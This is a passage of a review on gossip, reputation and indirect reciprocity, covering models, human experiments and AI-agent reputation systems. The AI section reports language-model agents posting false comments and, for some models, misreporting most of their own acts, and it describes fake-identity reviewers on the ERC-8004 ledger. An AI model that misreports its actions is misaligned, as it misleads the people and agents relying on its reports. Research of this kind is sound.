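Radzvilavicius and colleagues also asked whether people would come to take others' perspectives if they copied whoever earned more. For Stern Judging with the values above and no failed gifts, their formula gives two critical levels of E, 0.22 and 0.78. If E starts below 0.22, it falls to zero and defectors take over. If it starts higher, it settles at 0.78, where about 97% of opinions are good. Under Simple Standing, perspective-taking eventually disappears if strategies can change too.

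Under Stern Judging, E stops rising before it reaches 1 because perspective-taking lets people gain by thinking badly of others. If someone thinks everyone is bad and refuses to help anyone, his refusals look justified whenever observers adopt his view. He earns more than a resident at E = 0.9 (4.43 versus 3.90) but less at E = 0.5 (2.80 versus 3.50). Residents earn more than he does only when E is between the two critical levels.

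The model assumes that observers know what the donor really thinks, which is a serious problem for a working system. If they have to take his word for it, a defector can justify his refusals by declaring everyone bad. Observers also can't infer his view from the act itself, because they would then excuse every refusal. They need other evidence, such as the recipient's dealings with the donor's friends, and they should not rely on the donor's view too often.

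### Looking twice and forgiving once

In the model by Michel-Mata and colleagues, each observer picks several of a donor's acts at random, judges each act using their own opinion of its recipient, and approves of the donor if enough of the acts look good. Under "look twice, forgive once", the observer picks two acts and condemns the donor only if both look bad.

If half of all opinions are good, an act looks good to an observer half the time under Stern Judging, whatever the donor did. The share of good opinions therefore stays at 50% if observers judge by one act, but rises to 75% if they condemn someone only when two acts both look bad. As more opinions become good, donors and observers disagree about fewer recipients, so fewer acts look bad. With μ = 0.02, the share rises to 86% in the next round, then 93% and 98%, and settles at 99.96%.

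Michel-Mata and colleagues report that donors tried to help more than 99.8% of the time under all four assessment rules with b/c = 5. This figure includes the 2% of intended gifts that failed. Discriminators who looked at two actions and forgave one bad one were stable against both unconditional cooperators and defectors. Strict discriminators, who condemned anyone for a single bad act, did worse than those who looked at only one action, because each extra act they observed gave them another chance to see something bad.

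However, tolerant discriminators have the same weakness as a tolerant panel of two. Unconditional cooperators earn almost as much as the discriminators, and a player who occasionally and randomly refuses to help can earn slightly more.

The result therefore does not contradict the instability theorem for independent opinions. Michel-Mata and colleagues found that, under Image Scoring, a mixture of tolerant and strict discriminators could resist players who help at random, but the theorem does not rule this out for mixtures.

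Judging people by two acts instead of one does not help cooperation get started among defectors. Under private Stern Judging, defectors often approve of one another's refusals. A lone discriminator who judges by one act considers half of them good, but one who looks at two acts and forgives one bad one considers 62% good and wastes help on them. The method therefore needs a substantial number of users from the start.

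More observations make cooperation easier to reach, but people do not necessarily evolve to use them. When Michel-Mata and colleagues let players copy the number of acts others looked at, the population usually settled on the smallest number allowed above one, even though looking at more carried no penalty. Players who looked at more acts judged more accurately and approved of others more readily. Players who looked at fewer could therefore sometimes refuse to help them and still keep a good reputation.

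With three or more observations, the outcome can also depend on the opinions people start with. The published results assume that everyone starts with a good opinion of everyone else. A designer who gives new members a bad reputation by default could therefore get much less cooperation from the same rule.

The method also works when people use different assessment rules. In populations that mixed Image Scoring and Stern Judging, more than 97.5% of opinions were good whenever only discriminators remained. Observers using either rule judge behaviour towards good recipients the same way, and when they disagree about a first act, a second act gives them another chance to approve.

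Tolerance also helps when people can consider both their own experience of someone and that person's reputation. *Reputation or personal experience?* describes simulations in which a tolerant strategy that used both sources maintained cooperation under more norms than strategies based on reputation alone. The difference became clearer as errors increased.

### Keeping a graded score

Observers can also keep one misjudged act from ruining a reputation by remembering earlier acts. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) let each observer keep a private score for everyone, usually from −5 to 5. A good act adds one point and a bad act subtracts one, unless the score is already at the limit. When observers decide whom to help or how to judge a donor, they treat a score of 0 or more as good and anything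 lower as bad.

Suppose someone always behaves well, observers agree about everyone he meets, and an observer misreads 5% of his acts. With only two possible scores, the observer considers him bad 5% of the time. With three scores (−1, 0 and 1), this falls to 0.26%, because it takes at least two misreadings to turn the highest score into a bad one. On a scale from −5 to 5, the observer considers him bad in about two of every hundred million judgements.

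Observers can therefore hold slightly different scores without disagreeing about whom to help. Schmid and colleagues simulated how a population using scores from −3 to 3 recovers after one player wrongly considers another bad. Under Stern Judging, 50 players returned to full agreement after about 65 interactions, or 1.3 times the population size. With only good and bad labels, it took about 175.

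They then repeated the contests between each leading-eight strategy, unconditional cooperators and defectors, using the same error and observation rates as the 2018 experiment. Three strategies now dominated more than 80% of the time and produced nearly 90% cooperation. A fourth reached almost 70%, although its players had considered everyone bad when they used simple labels. Even when observers misread one act in ten, the three best strategies kept cooperation above 80%.

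The other four, which include Simple Standing and Stern Judging, still lost to defectors. Their players now nearly always thought well of one another, so disagreement was no longer the main problem. All four rules approve when a bad person refuses to help another bad person. Schmid and colleagues conclude that a successful rule must condemn such refusals when information is private and unreliable.

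A longer scale is not always better. A defector with a score of 5 has to refuse six times before an observer who sees every act considers him bad, and he may receive help until then. Someone at −5 needs five good acts to recover. A medium-sized scale produced the most cooperation for the four successful strategies. Changing from two scores to three reduced the share of consistent standing, the most successful strategy with simple labels, from 89% to 46%.

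In this model, unlike the graded model of Mun and colleagues, donors either help fully or refuse, and the score affects only how quickly an observer changes his mind.

### Why random forgiveness does more harm than good

Observers who occasionally overlook a bad act can still disagree, because each decides separately and one may forgive an act that another condemns. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* tests this kind of forgiveness with the leading eight. Under generous assessment, an observer who would normally judge someone bad judges him good instead with some probability.

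One test used a population of 30 L1 players (L1 is a leading-eight strategy), 30 unconditional cooperators and 30 defectors. The table shows the opinions L1 players held when they misread 5% of acts, forgave 5% of bad verdicts, or did both.

| | L1 players considered bad | Defectors considered good |
|---|---|---|
| No errors, no forgiveness | 0% | 0% |
| Forgiveness only | 4.1% | 7.2% |
| Errors only | 11.6% | 7.5% |
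| Errors and forgiveness | 12.5% | 13.9% |

Forgiveness made L1 players think worse of one another, even without errors, because it created the kind of disagreement it was meant to repair. A player who forgives a defector considers him good, and therefore condemns another L1 player who still considers him bad and refuses to help him.

Looking twice avoids much of this harm because forgiveness then depends on what else the donor did. Suppose observers agree that all recipients are good and misjudge 2% of acts. Forgiving 5% of bad verdicts at random barely reduces the share of observers who condemn someone who always helps, from 2% to 1.9%, but raises the share who approve of a defector from 2% to 6.9%. Judging two acts and forgiving one bad verdict reduces the share who condemn the helper to 0.04% and raises the share who approve of the defector to only 4%.

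Generous action, in which a player occasionally helps someone he considers bad, did less damage. In the same population, with errors, it reduced the share of L1 players considered bad from 11.6% to 10.9% and left opinions of defectors almost unchanged. It increased cooperation in a few cases but never produced full cooperation in a noisy environment. Random forgiveness would not cause disagreement if everyone forgave the same people at the same time, but that would require a public announcement or some other way to coordinate.

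## Evidence from experiments and field studies with people

Gossip can sustain cooperation in the way the models describe only if people pass on their opinions, listeners adopt them, observers end up agreeing about the same person, and donors help more as a result. Experiments and field studies provide good evidence that people pass on opinions and that listeners adopt them. Hardly anyone has measured whether observers end up agreeing, so researchers who find that gossip increases cooperation cannot tell whether agreement was the reason.

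### Passing opinions on

Sommerfeld (2008), in *Behaviour from an Evolutionary Point of View*, describes an experiment that he and three colleagues published in 2007. The 126 students played a donation game on computers in groups of nine. A donor could pay €1.25 to give the recipient €2. In some rounds, participants saw up to six of another player's past decisions and wrote a comment of at most 50 characters about that player. In later rounds, this comment was sometimes all a donor knew about the player.

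The more often players had helped, the better the comments they received. On a scale from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive), writers rated their comments on someone who had always helped about 3.4 points higher than their comments on someone who never had. However, nobody in this experiment stood to gain by lying.

In *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated*, Testori, Hemelrijk and Beersma (2022) review experiments on honesty that use trust games, in which one player sends money to another, who can return some of it. In Fehr and Sutter's experiment, 75% of messages about other players were true, 7% were false and the rest were unclear. In another experiment, participants lied twice as often when they competed with each other. Most of their lies exaggerated how well or badly someone had behaved, in order to help the listener.

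In *Gossip and reputation in everyday life*, Dores Cruz, Thielmann and colleagues (2021) texted 309 people in the Netherlands a link to a survey four times a day for ten days. Each survey asked whether they had told or heard anything about an absent person since the previous survey. Participants reported 5,284 cases of gossip in 9,923 replies. About 61% of the reports contained information about the person's trustworthiness, but only 15% concerned a broken norm. Participants rated 36% of the gossip as negative, 33% as positive and the rest as neutral.

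In three-quarters of cases, the information came from first-hand experience, so everyday gossip looks more like asking a witness. This fits poorly with the peer-to-peer gossip model, in which opinions had passed through about 11 rounds of copying even at the minimum amount of gossip for Stern Judging.

People also choose whom they gossip with, whereas listeners in the models are drawn at random. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants valued their relationship with the person they gossiped with at 71 and their relationship with the person they discussed at 48. They valued the second relationship even less when the gossip was about a broken norm. Brown University (2025) reports that people consider how popular a listener is and how distant the listener is from the person being discussed, which lets news spread widely without reaching that person. A person's friends may therefore be the last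 to hear anything bad about him, so gossip can bring most observers into agreement while leaving his friends with a different opinion.

### Adopting what others say

Gossip influenced participants even when they could see the facts for themselves, although Sommerfeld's team had expected them to ignore it. The researchers showed donors six real decisions by the recipient with an invented comment, such as "nasty miser" or "generous player!", and told them that the comment described those decisions. Donors helped 62% of the time without a comment, 75% with a favourable one and 50% with an unfavourable one. Between the two rounds with comments, 44% of participants changed their decision, and 79% of these followed the gossip.

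These figures allow a rough estimate of the consultation probability Q. If each participant either adopted the opinion in the comment or kept his own, and then helped everyone he considered good and nobody else, the 25-point difference implies a Q of 0.25. But even with a full record in front of them, participants helped about 27% of players who had never helped and 79% of those who always had. Allowing for this, Q could be as high as 0.25/0.52, or about 0.5. With the experiment's benefit-to-cost ratio of 1.6 and μ = 0.02, Stern Judging would require a Q of about 0.59, so a single comment of this kind would not be enough.

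Participants paid little attention to who had written a comment. In another pair of rounds, donors read one comment about the recipient and a second, invented comment about the person who wrote the first. Whether the second comment praised or criticised that person made no detectable difference to how often donors helped.

Dores Cruz and colleagues also found that listeners mostly believed the gossip they received. They rated it 6.37 on average on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true), and considered 63% of it definitely true. These ratings don't show how much of the gossip was true. Listeners believed gossip slightly less if the speaker had a conflict of interest with them or with the person under discussion. Hearing it from more people made no difference to how much they believed it, although Takács and colleagues cite an earlier study in which several independent sources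 made gossip more credible.

In 335 cases, participants heard gossip about the trustworthiness of someone they had evaluated before the ten days began. The more trustworthy the gossip made that person appear, the more participants valued the relationship afterwards, allowing for their earlier evaluation, and the more willing they were to help. But the researchers did not control who heard what, so something else, such as a quarrel, could have caused both the gossip and the change of opinion. The researchers also recorded only intentions to help, not actual help.

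Sommerfeld, Krambeck and Milinski (2008), in *Multiple gossip statements and their effect on reputation and trustworthiness*, tested whether several comments work better than one. Their 132 students played in 11 groups of 12, with the same payoffs as before. Each participant met the same recipient three times without knowing it, and saw the recipient's six decisions one time, one comment about them another time, and three comments by different writers another time, in random order. The table shows how often donors helped, as estimated from the lines the researchers fitted to the results.

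| What the donor saw | Recipient had helped once in six rounds | Recipient had helped every time | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six decisions | 37% | 80% | 43 points |
| One comment | 26% | 75% | 49 points |
| Three comments | 16% | 84% | 68 points |

Donors distinguished more sharply between helpful and unhelpful recipients after reading three comments than after observing the recipients' behaviour directly. Sommerfeld and colleagues emphasise that the recipient's record explained 98% of the variation in help after three comments and only 46% after direct observation. But these percentages describe six group averages, so they greatly overstate how predictable individual donors were.

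Other rounds used invented comments that contradicted one another. When two comments were unfavourable and one was favourable, 32% of donors helped, compared with 71% when two were favourable and one was unfavourable. If donors had copied one of the three comments at random, changing one comment could have shifted the share who helped by at most 33 percentage points. The observed difference was 39 points. With only 11 groups, the excess could be due to chance, but it suggests that people weigh comments against each other or follow the majority. If so, a lone liar would have less influence than in models where people copy a random peer.

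### Agreement about the same person

The closest measure of agreement between observers in these two experiments is the correlation between the writer's and a reader's ratings of the same comment. It was about 0.32 in the first experiment, for comments based on six decisions, and 0.45 in the second. It rose to 0.62 when the researchers averaged each reader's ratings over three comments and did the same for the writers' ratings. These correlations are not values of ρ, because participants rated comments and neither experiment compared two observers' opinions of the same player. But they show that two people can interpret the same few words quite differently, a source of error that models of perfect copying leave out.

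Jolly and Chang, in *Gossip drives vicarious learning and facilitates social connection*, came closer to measuring agreement. Groups of six played a public goods game, in which each member decides how much to contribute to a common fund. In one condition, according to Reed College's *Secrets Do Make Friends*, players could see only their neighbours' contributions but could talk to people who had seen others. Participants who chatted with each other formed similar impressions of the other players, according to Dartmouth's *Psst! Have You Heard That Gossip Isn’t All Bad?* (2021). This is what the gossip models predict. Learning whether the effect is large enough to stabilise cooperation would require calculating ρ for pairs who talked and for pairs who did not.

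The clearest field evidence on agreement comes from the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. In *Hadza Hunter-Gatherers Disagree on Perceptions of Moral Character* (2020), 94 judges ranked the people in their camps, giving 802 observations. The judges agreed on which traits make up a good character, but disagreed about who had one and who was generous or honest. They agreed more about who worked hard and who hunted well. The Hadza resemble a model population under private assessment, whose members use the same criteria but form different opinions of the same person.

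Information may still have spread among the Hadza. Opinions can correlate only if some people are better regarded than others, and Hadza individuals' contributions in one year did not predict their contributions in later years. If nobody is reliably more generous than anyone else, observers who remember different occasions will disagree, even if they talk a lot about other things. Earlier studies in Western populations did find agreement about character.

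Even people who know the same facts may judge them differently. In *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, a 2026 paper, participants rated donors from 0 to 100 in 16 scenarios. The scenarios varied what the donor did, whether the recipient had a good reputation, and whether each of them belonged to the participant's own group. The researchers hypothesized that people take more account of the recipient's reputation when the donor and recipient both belong to their own group. If they do, two groups reading the same public record would apply different assessment rules to it. Because all participants in such an experiment read the same descriptions, the spread of their ratings also measures how much people disagree when they have the same information.

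The 2025 paper *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity* describes a similar experiment with 18 scenarios. Participants gave neutral ratings to recipients they knew nothing about. A model with only good and bad opinions cannot represent a neutral rating, so anyone who fits such a model to people's answers must decide how to count it.

### Effects on cooperation

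Researchers disagree about whether gossip increases cooperation, partly because they compare it with different things. In Sommerfeld's second experiment, gossip directed help towards people who had earned it but did not increase the total compared with direct observation. The fitted lines show that donors who had read one comment helped less often than those who had seen the facts, whatever the recipient's record. Donors who had read three comments helped more often than those who had seen the facts only if the recipient had helped every time. Testori and colleagues summarise Sommerfeld's two experiments as showing that gossip reduced cooperation in the first and increased it in the second, but the fitted lines do not support their summary of the second.

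Gossip does better when the alternative is no information at all. Reed College reports that in Jolly and Chang's experiment, gossip kept the game from turning into selfish hoarding. But in such experiments, people may help more because observers agree about them or because they expect others to talk. *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity* points out that in many gossip experiments, people face the threat of gossip but nobody actually gossips. Higher cooperation in those experiments shows that people care about their reputations, but not that gossip produces agreement.

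An online experiment with 265 people compared gossip with punishment over four rounds of a public goods game. Some participants could send notes about group members to those members' future partners, some could give up points to deduct points from others, some could do both, and some could do neither. With gossip, the average contribution was 7.4 points per round instead of 6.4, a difference of borderline statistical significance, and participants earned a total of 64 points instead of 56. Punishment did not clearly raise contributions, and it reduced earnings from 65 points to 55. The contrast is partly due to the design, because notes were free while both the punisher and the punished lost points.

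In a later trust game without gossip or punishment, participants who had previously been able to gossip sent more money than the others and returned a larger share of what they received (40% compared with 32%).

In daily life people both confront those who break norms and gossip about them. Molho, Tybur and colleagues, in *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, collected 1,507 reports of broken norms from 257 people. Participants confronted or gossiped depending on the situation, and were more likely to confront the offender when they were the victims.

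Gossip does not always help. In Samu and Takács's experiment, described earlier, letting people cross-check what they heard did not increase cooperation. Fonseca and Peters (2018) had investors in a trust game send one another messages about the people they had dealt with. Testori and colleagues report that cooperation was lower when the experimenters distorted these messages than with accurate summaries. Inaccuracies that participants introduced themselves increased cooperation. Most people who lied were trying to punish defectors or help the listener, so the effect of false gossip depends on who alters it and why.

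Testori and colleagues' study is a computer simulation. Their agents met in pairs and told each partner about the previous one. "Pro-social" agents reported truthfully, "pro-self" agents always reported a defection, whether or not one had occurred, and "emotion-venting" agents spoke only when the previous partner had defected. When partners met at random and copied each other's level of cooperation, truthful gossip led to about as much cooperation as direct experience alone, while the other two kinds of gossip reduced it. The results identify motives that researchers should test in people but are not evidence of how people behave.

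The evidence for public observation is more direct. Sommerfeld describes an earlier experiment in which students gave substantially more to climate protection when others could see their donations. Takács and colleagues cite a study by Wedekind and Milinski in which participants could see one another's records and preferred to help those who had helped others. They add that public scores can lose their effect if they rate whole groups instead of individuals. In these experiments, everyone had access to the same record, but the researchers did not measure whether people drew the same conclusions from it.

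Sommerfeld's two experiments are also limited as tests of the theory. Participants could see how often a player had helped, but not whether the people that player refused had deserved help. They could only count acts of help, as in Image Scoring, and under that rule cooperation is unstable even when observers fully agree. An experiment on the benefits of agreement must therefore show observers whom each donor helped or refused.

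### An experiment to estimate h and h_G

Researchers could run such an experiment with recorded decisions. They would first have 12 people play a donation game for money, choosing players who help about equally often, so that differences between them create little correlation. They would then show the decisions to groups of 12 new participants, the observers. Each group would work under one of four conditions:

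- Under private observation, each observer sees different acts by each donor. This gives the correlation that arises without any sharing.
- Under joint observation, all observers see the same acts but cannot communicate.
- With gossip, observers see different acts, then read the opinions of randomly chosen peers over several rounds.
- With a public record, observers see different acts, and everyone also sees one observer's published verdict on each donor.

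The procedure would be the same in each condition:

1. Before showing an act, ask the observer whether the recipient is good or bad. Afterwards, ask the same about the donor.
2. After any sharing, ask every observer to mark all 12 recorded players as good or bad and to choose which of them to help. Carry out one of these choices at random, with real money. Do not pay observers for agreeing, because they would then guess what others think.
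3. Calculate h and h_G as before. Since the observers do not judge themselves, the formula is now h_G = (12m/h − 1)/11, where m is again the mean squared share of good opinions.
4. Use the answers from the first step to estimate Δ_G and Δ_B, which describe the observers' assessment rule.

Researchers could use these four numbers to check the α conditions for the rule people use, instead of assuming Stern Judging or Simple Standing.

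The first Sommerfeld experiment suggests how large the study should be. If observers adopt a published verdict with a probability Q between 0.25 and 0.5, the public record should raise ρ by Q², or 0.06 to 0.25. If estimates of ρ vary between groups with a standard deviation of 0.1, 20 groups per condition (960 observers in all) would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.09. For the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.06, they would need more than 40 groups per condition. A single round of gossip between random peers would have an even smaller effect, so that condition needs several rounds.

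Researchers should also warn observers that acts shown on screen may be reversed, then reverse some for a single observer and others for the whole group. Comparing the final opinions with the true records would show whether sharing corrects mistakes or only spreads them.

To test whether agreement increases cooperation, the observers would then play the donation game among themselves under the same condition. Donors would always know that each of the others will see one of their acts, so fear of being watched would be the same in every condition. Sharing could then explain a difference in cooperation between conditions, and researchers could check whether the groups with the highest ρ also cooperate most.

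## Shared reputations among AI agents

People choose whom to watch, whom to gossip with and whom to believe. The designer of a group of AI agents (programs that act without step-by-step instructions) can decide much of this for them. Three research systems do this in different ways. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lets language models comment on one another in plain words. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to choose its own acts and the ratings it gives others. *Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026) has agents average their opinions with those of nearby agents. A fourth system, ERC-8004, is already in public use. It is a register of AI agents on Ethereum and two other blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single operator controls. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines its first months.

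| System | Who observes an act | What they pass on | Who can read it | Can opinions differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | The recipient | A written comment | Every agent | Yes, agents may interpret a comment differently |
| Lin and colleagues | The recipient | A number from 0 to 1 | Every agent | No, each agent has one public score |
| Wu | Agents in the same group or within view | An opinion from −1 to 1 | Agents within a set distance | Yes, unless the distance covers everyone |
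| ERC-8004 | The client | A score with up to two labels | Anyone | Yes, readers choose how to combine scores |

Software agents should need much less communication to keep a common record than people need to gossip. In the peer-to-peer model with 100 people, even the minimum for Stern Judging was more than eleven consultations per game. Agents that share a log need one post per game, which all of them can read. This comparison is an inference, since none of the three research teams measured the amount of communication.

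### Comments in plain language

In Zhu and colleagues' study, nine agents play 36 donation games with b = 5 and c = 1. Each pair meets only once, so no agent can directly return another's help, and each agent is the donor four times. The recipient comments on the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism, and every agent reads the log of comments before it acts. The agents have instructions to maximise their own long-term payoff but none to cooperate.

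The researchers tested eight language models, with five runs each. Without comments, GPT-4o mini helped 36% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite helped 8% of the time, and the other six never helped. With comments, cooperation ranged from 60% to 100%. The models all date from 2024 or 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

Some of this cooperation did not depend on reputation. The instructions for these runs presented the game as continuing indefinitely. When they instead said that it would end after 36 games, a good reputation no longer had any value in theory, because the last donor has no reason to help, so neither does the one before, and so on back to the first game. The reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.1 never helped under these instructions, even with comments, and o4-mini helped 2% of the time, but GPT-4o mini still helped 96% of the time. A designer who tested a reputation system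 only with GPT-4o mini would therefore mistake the model's own tendency to cooperate for an effect of the system.

Some of the comments were false. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite praised one donor for cooperating when the donor had refused, and Qwen3 accused another donor that had helped of refusing. With most models, ordinary agents still earned more than a pair of colluding defectors who praised each other and slandered everyone else.

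Letting donors report their own actions did more damage. Cooperation fell from 94% to 15% with Llama 4 Maverick, from 73% to 22% with Kimi-K2, and from 69% to zero with Qwen3, whose donors misreported 64% of their acts. It stayed above 70% with the other five models, and only for those does Zhu and colleagues' conclusion hold that cooperation generally survives such self-reports.

### Signals need an agreed meaning

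The same team then replaced the comments with a single digit, 0 or 1. The instructions defined 1 as approval and 0 as a warning in one version, and left the digits undefined in the other. The table shows how often donors helped.

| Model | No signals | Comments | 0 or 1, no agreed meaning | 0 or 1, agreed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (chat) | 0% | 94% | 87% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
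| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 26% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 10% | 81% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 3% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (reasoning) | 0% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 19% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 20% | 99% |
| Average | 6% | 86% | 43% | 77% |

On average, giving the digits an agreed meaning raises cooperation by 34 percentage points, and replacing them with comments adds another 9. Zhu and colleagues conclude that digits cannot fully replace comments, because four models cooperated less with digits even when the digits' meaning was clear. But with five runs per model, none of those four differences is more than about 1.2 times its standard error. The evidence that agents need an agreed meaning is much stronger than the evidence that they need rich language.

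In one game between two o4-mini agents, the donor refused to help, reasoning that nobody had established what the digits meant, so earning a good digit might never bring it any help. The recipient then posted a 0, as the other version's instructions would have required. The two agents would have used the same code, but the donor had no reason to expect this.

Comments avoid this problem because language models have already learned from human text what praise and criticism mean. The researchers acknowledge that their results may depend on this prior learning. Where agents exchange numbers or labels, it is safest to define what these mean in every agent's instructions.

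Agents may also need to be told which acts earn a good reputation. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, gave 21 models 43,200 descriptions of someone helping or refusing to help, and asked whether that person was good or bad. Nearly all the models agreed when the recipient was good. When the recipient was bad, most fell somewhere between Image Scoring and Simple Standing, while Llama 3.3 70B was close to Stern Judging. In the researchers' simulations, Llama's rule produced the most cooperation when reputations were public and almost none when they were private. Because models judge differently, a group that mixes them may disagree even if all its members read the same ledger.

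Telling the models in general terms to cooperate does not solve this. When Pires and colleagues told some of the models to maximise cooperation, all of those models moved towards Image Scoring. Under that rule, even when observers agree on reputations, nobody has a reason to discriminate between good and bad recipients. Telling the models which assessment rule to use would probably work better.

### Learning how to judge

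In Lin and colleagues' game, a donor chooses how much to help, from not at all to fully, and the recipient adds a rating between 0 and 1 to the donor's public history. The agent has to learn from its payoffs what these ratings mean and how to give them.

Learning to rate is difficult because a rating affects the rater only indirectly. If the agent rates Bob highly, others may help Bob more, Bob may then help more himself, and some of that help may eventually reach the agent. Standard trial-and-error methods see only the final payoff. The new method instead traces the chain:

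1. The agent plays against the others and records their public acts and ratings.
2. It fits a model of each opponent to these records.
3. It replays the games with the fitted models, calculates how a small change in its own acts or ratings would alter its later payoffs, and adjusts both.

In the most demanding test, the agent faced a defector and a player who helps more when both his own ratings and the recipient's are high. The agent reached 99% of a benchmark payoff based on full cooperation. Standard learning methods reached 69% to 80% and settled on actions and ratings that hardly varied with the circumstances. With two Stern Judging opponents, the agent learned to discriminate in seven out of ten runs.

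The same players meet repeatedly in these games, so direct reciprocity may contribute to these figures. When each player met every other player only once in each role, the payoff in the most demanding test fell from 99% to 79% of the benchmark, and the agent gave everyone the same rating.

An agent that learns to rate others for its own benefit won't necessarily rate them accurately. When its opponents rated donors only by how much they gave, the agent learned to give everyone close to the maximum rating, because well-rated players helped it more. If every agent did this, h would approach 1 and the ratings would contain no information.

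Because the opponents in these tests followed fixed rules, the results show only that a newcomer can learn an existing code, which is easier than getting a whole population to agree on a new one.

### Opinions that spread between neighbours

The agents in Wu's study also learn by trial and error, but they judge by fixed rules and share their opinions truthfully. In one game, 15 agents sit at three tables of five and play a Prisoner's Dilemma with everyone at their table. The program reshuffles the tables in each of 1,000 rounds. Agents see only what happens at their own table, then average their opinions with those of all agents within a "broadcast radius". (The study uses the symbol ρ for this radius, which has nothing to do with opinion correlation.)

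The agents learned to defect without reputations but cooperated in about 95% of rounds with them, whatever the radius. Wu suggests that gossip added little because agents soon met most of the others anyway.

Another possible explanation is that the program adds each agent's reputation, a number between −1 and 1, directly to its payoff. Among cooperators, an agent that always defects earns 3 per round instead of 2, but its reputation approaches −1 instead of 1. Its total is about 2, compared with 3 for a cooperator, even if nobody treats it worse. The 95% is evidence that designers can train agents to value a good name, which they cannot do with people, but not that agents cooperate because others reward good reputations.

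The second game, Harvest, is a better test of sharing opinions. Ten agents collect apples that grow back only if others remain nearby, and they can temporarily remove one another with a beam. Agents without reputations collected about 50 apples each, while those with reputations collected more than 110, even when they did not share opinions. Sharing opinions with everyone raised the harvest further and made it last longer, but the apples were less evenly distributed. Wu's explanation is that an agent with a bad reputation becomes a target for everyone and has little chance to recover. Sharing only with nearby agents kept most of the benefit without the added inequality.

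### A public ledger in use

ERC-8004 went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. By 13 May, it had more than 170,000 registered agents and 150,000 feedback records across the three blockchains. Each record lists the agent, the client who rated it, a score and up to two labels, such as "uptime". The client can attach a file with evidence, such as proof of payment. If the client later withdraws the rating, it stays on the ledger but is marked as revoked.

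Everyone can read the same records on the ledger, but clients choose their own labels and scales, so the scores have no agreed meaning and are not comparable. *AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for safer payments between agents, cites findings that more than 98% of the records contain neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. A single top score was enough to lift the median rated agent above a trust threshold of 90.

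Faking a reputation is also cheap. Xiong and colleagues put the median cost at 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. The register prevents owners from rating their own agents, but owners can get around this by using other addresses. The researchers flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum as part of coordinated groups of fake identities, and 59.2% and 90.6% on the other two. Without those reviewers' feedback, 15.8% of rated agents on Ethereum would have no valid rating, as would 77.9% and 86.8% on the other two.

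### Agents that make the same mistakes

Even honest reviewers may not be independent if they run on the same model. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, asked language models to choose the true answer from two options and measured how often they erred on the same questions. The correlation between two agents' errors, written here as κ, was about 0.68 for agents on the same model and 0.40 for agents on different ones. The number of independent agents that a group of N is worth is

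N/[1 + (N − 1)κ]

Ten agents running on the same model are therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent agents, and ten running on different models to about 2.2. Adding more agents barely helps, because the equivalent number of independent agents cannot exceed 1/κ, which is about 1.5 for a single model. In the experiments, groups of 5 and 40 agents were equally accurate within the margin of error.

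These quiz questions don't show whether errors in judging donors are similarly correlated. If they are, panels lose much of their value. When three members each err in 2% of verdicts and decide by majority, the panel is wrong about 0.12% of the time if they err independently. If the three instead share a single verdict with probability 0.68, also wrong 2% of the time, and otherwise judge independently, the panel is wrong 1.4% of the time, nearly twelve times as often.

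Under Stern Judging, a partial overlap in errors slows the spread of disagreement but does not prevent it. When everyone watches every act, the probability that exactly one of two observers errs becomes 2μ(1 − μ)(1 − κ). With μ = 0.02 and κ = 0.68, this is 1.3%, compared with 3.9% for independent errors, so disagreement spreads about a third as fast but still reaches 50%. Agents on the same model therefore need to share their verdicts, just as people do.

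Using models from different suppliers only partly solves this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often give the same wrong answer, especially if both are accurate or they come from the same company. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) calls the number of suppliers a weak guide to independence. Begin and colleagues also gave agents running on the same model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, which lowered κ from 0.60 to 0.44 without a clear loss of accuracy.

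Conversation can make agents even more alike. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that interacting agents make correlated errors and converge in their preferences, and that the remedies tested did not remove the problem. Fadel (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, runs the same agents on their own over the same rounds to separate the effect of conversation from that of a shared model. A reputation system needs this baseline too, because agents on the same model may agree about Bob without having communicated.

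### What to log: a common ledger or peer messages

Suppose a designer has 20 agents playing the donation game and wants to compare a common ledger with private messages between peers. Neither the ledger nor the messages show what the agents believe, so the designer has to record their opinions separately. This should be easier than with people, because the designer can copy an agent with its memory, ask the copy whether each of the other 19 agents is good or bad, and then delete the copy without affecting the original.

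The table lists what to record.

| Record | Contents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Acts | Time, donor, recipient, help or refusal according to the payment system | Accuracy |
| Opinions | Time, observer, agent judged, good or bad | h and h_G |
| Agents | Model version, instructions, owner | Correlation within and between models |
| Ledger entries | Author, act, verdict, any later withdrawal | Errors by witnesses |
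| Ledger reads | Reader, entry, time | Whether agents saw the same entries |
| Peer messages | Sender, receiver, agent discussed, opinion, and the act or message it came from | Consultation probability Q and copying errors |

The calculation is the same for both systems:

1. At regular intervals, collect all 380 opinions and calculate h, h_G and ρ with the formula for an image matrix.
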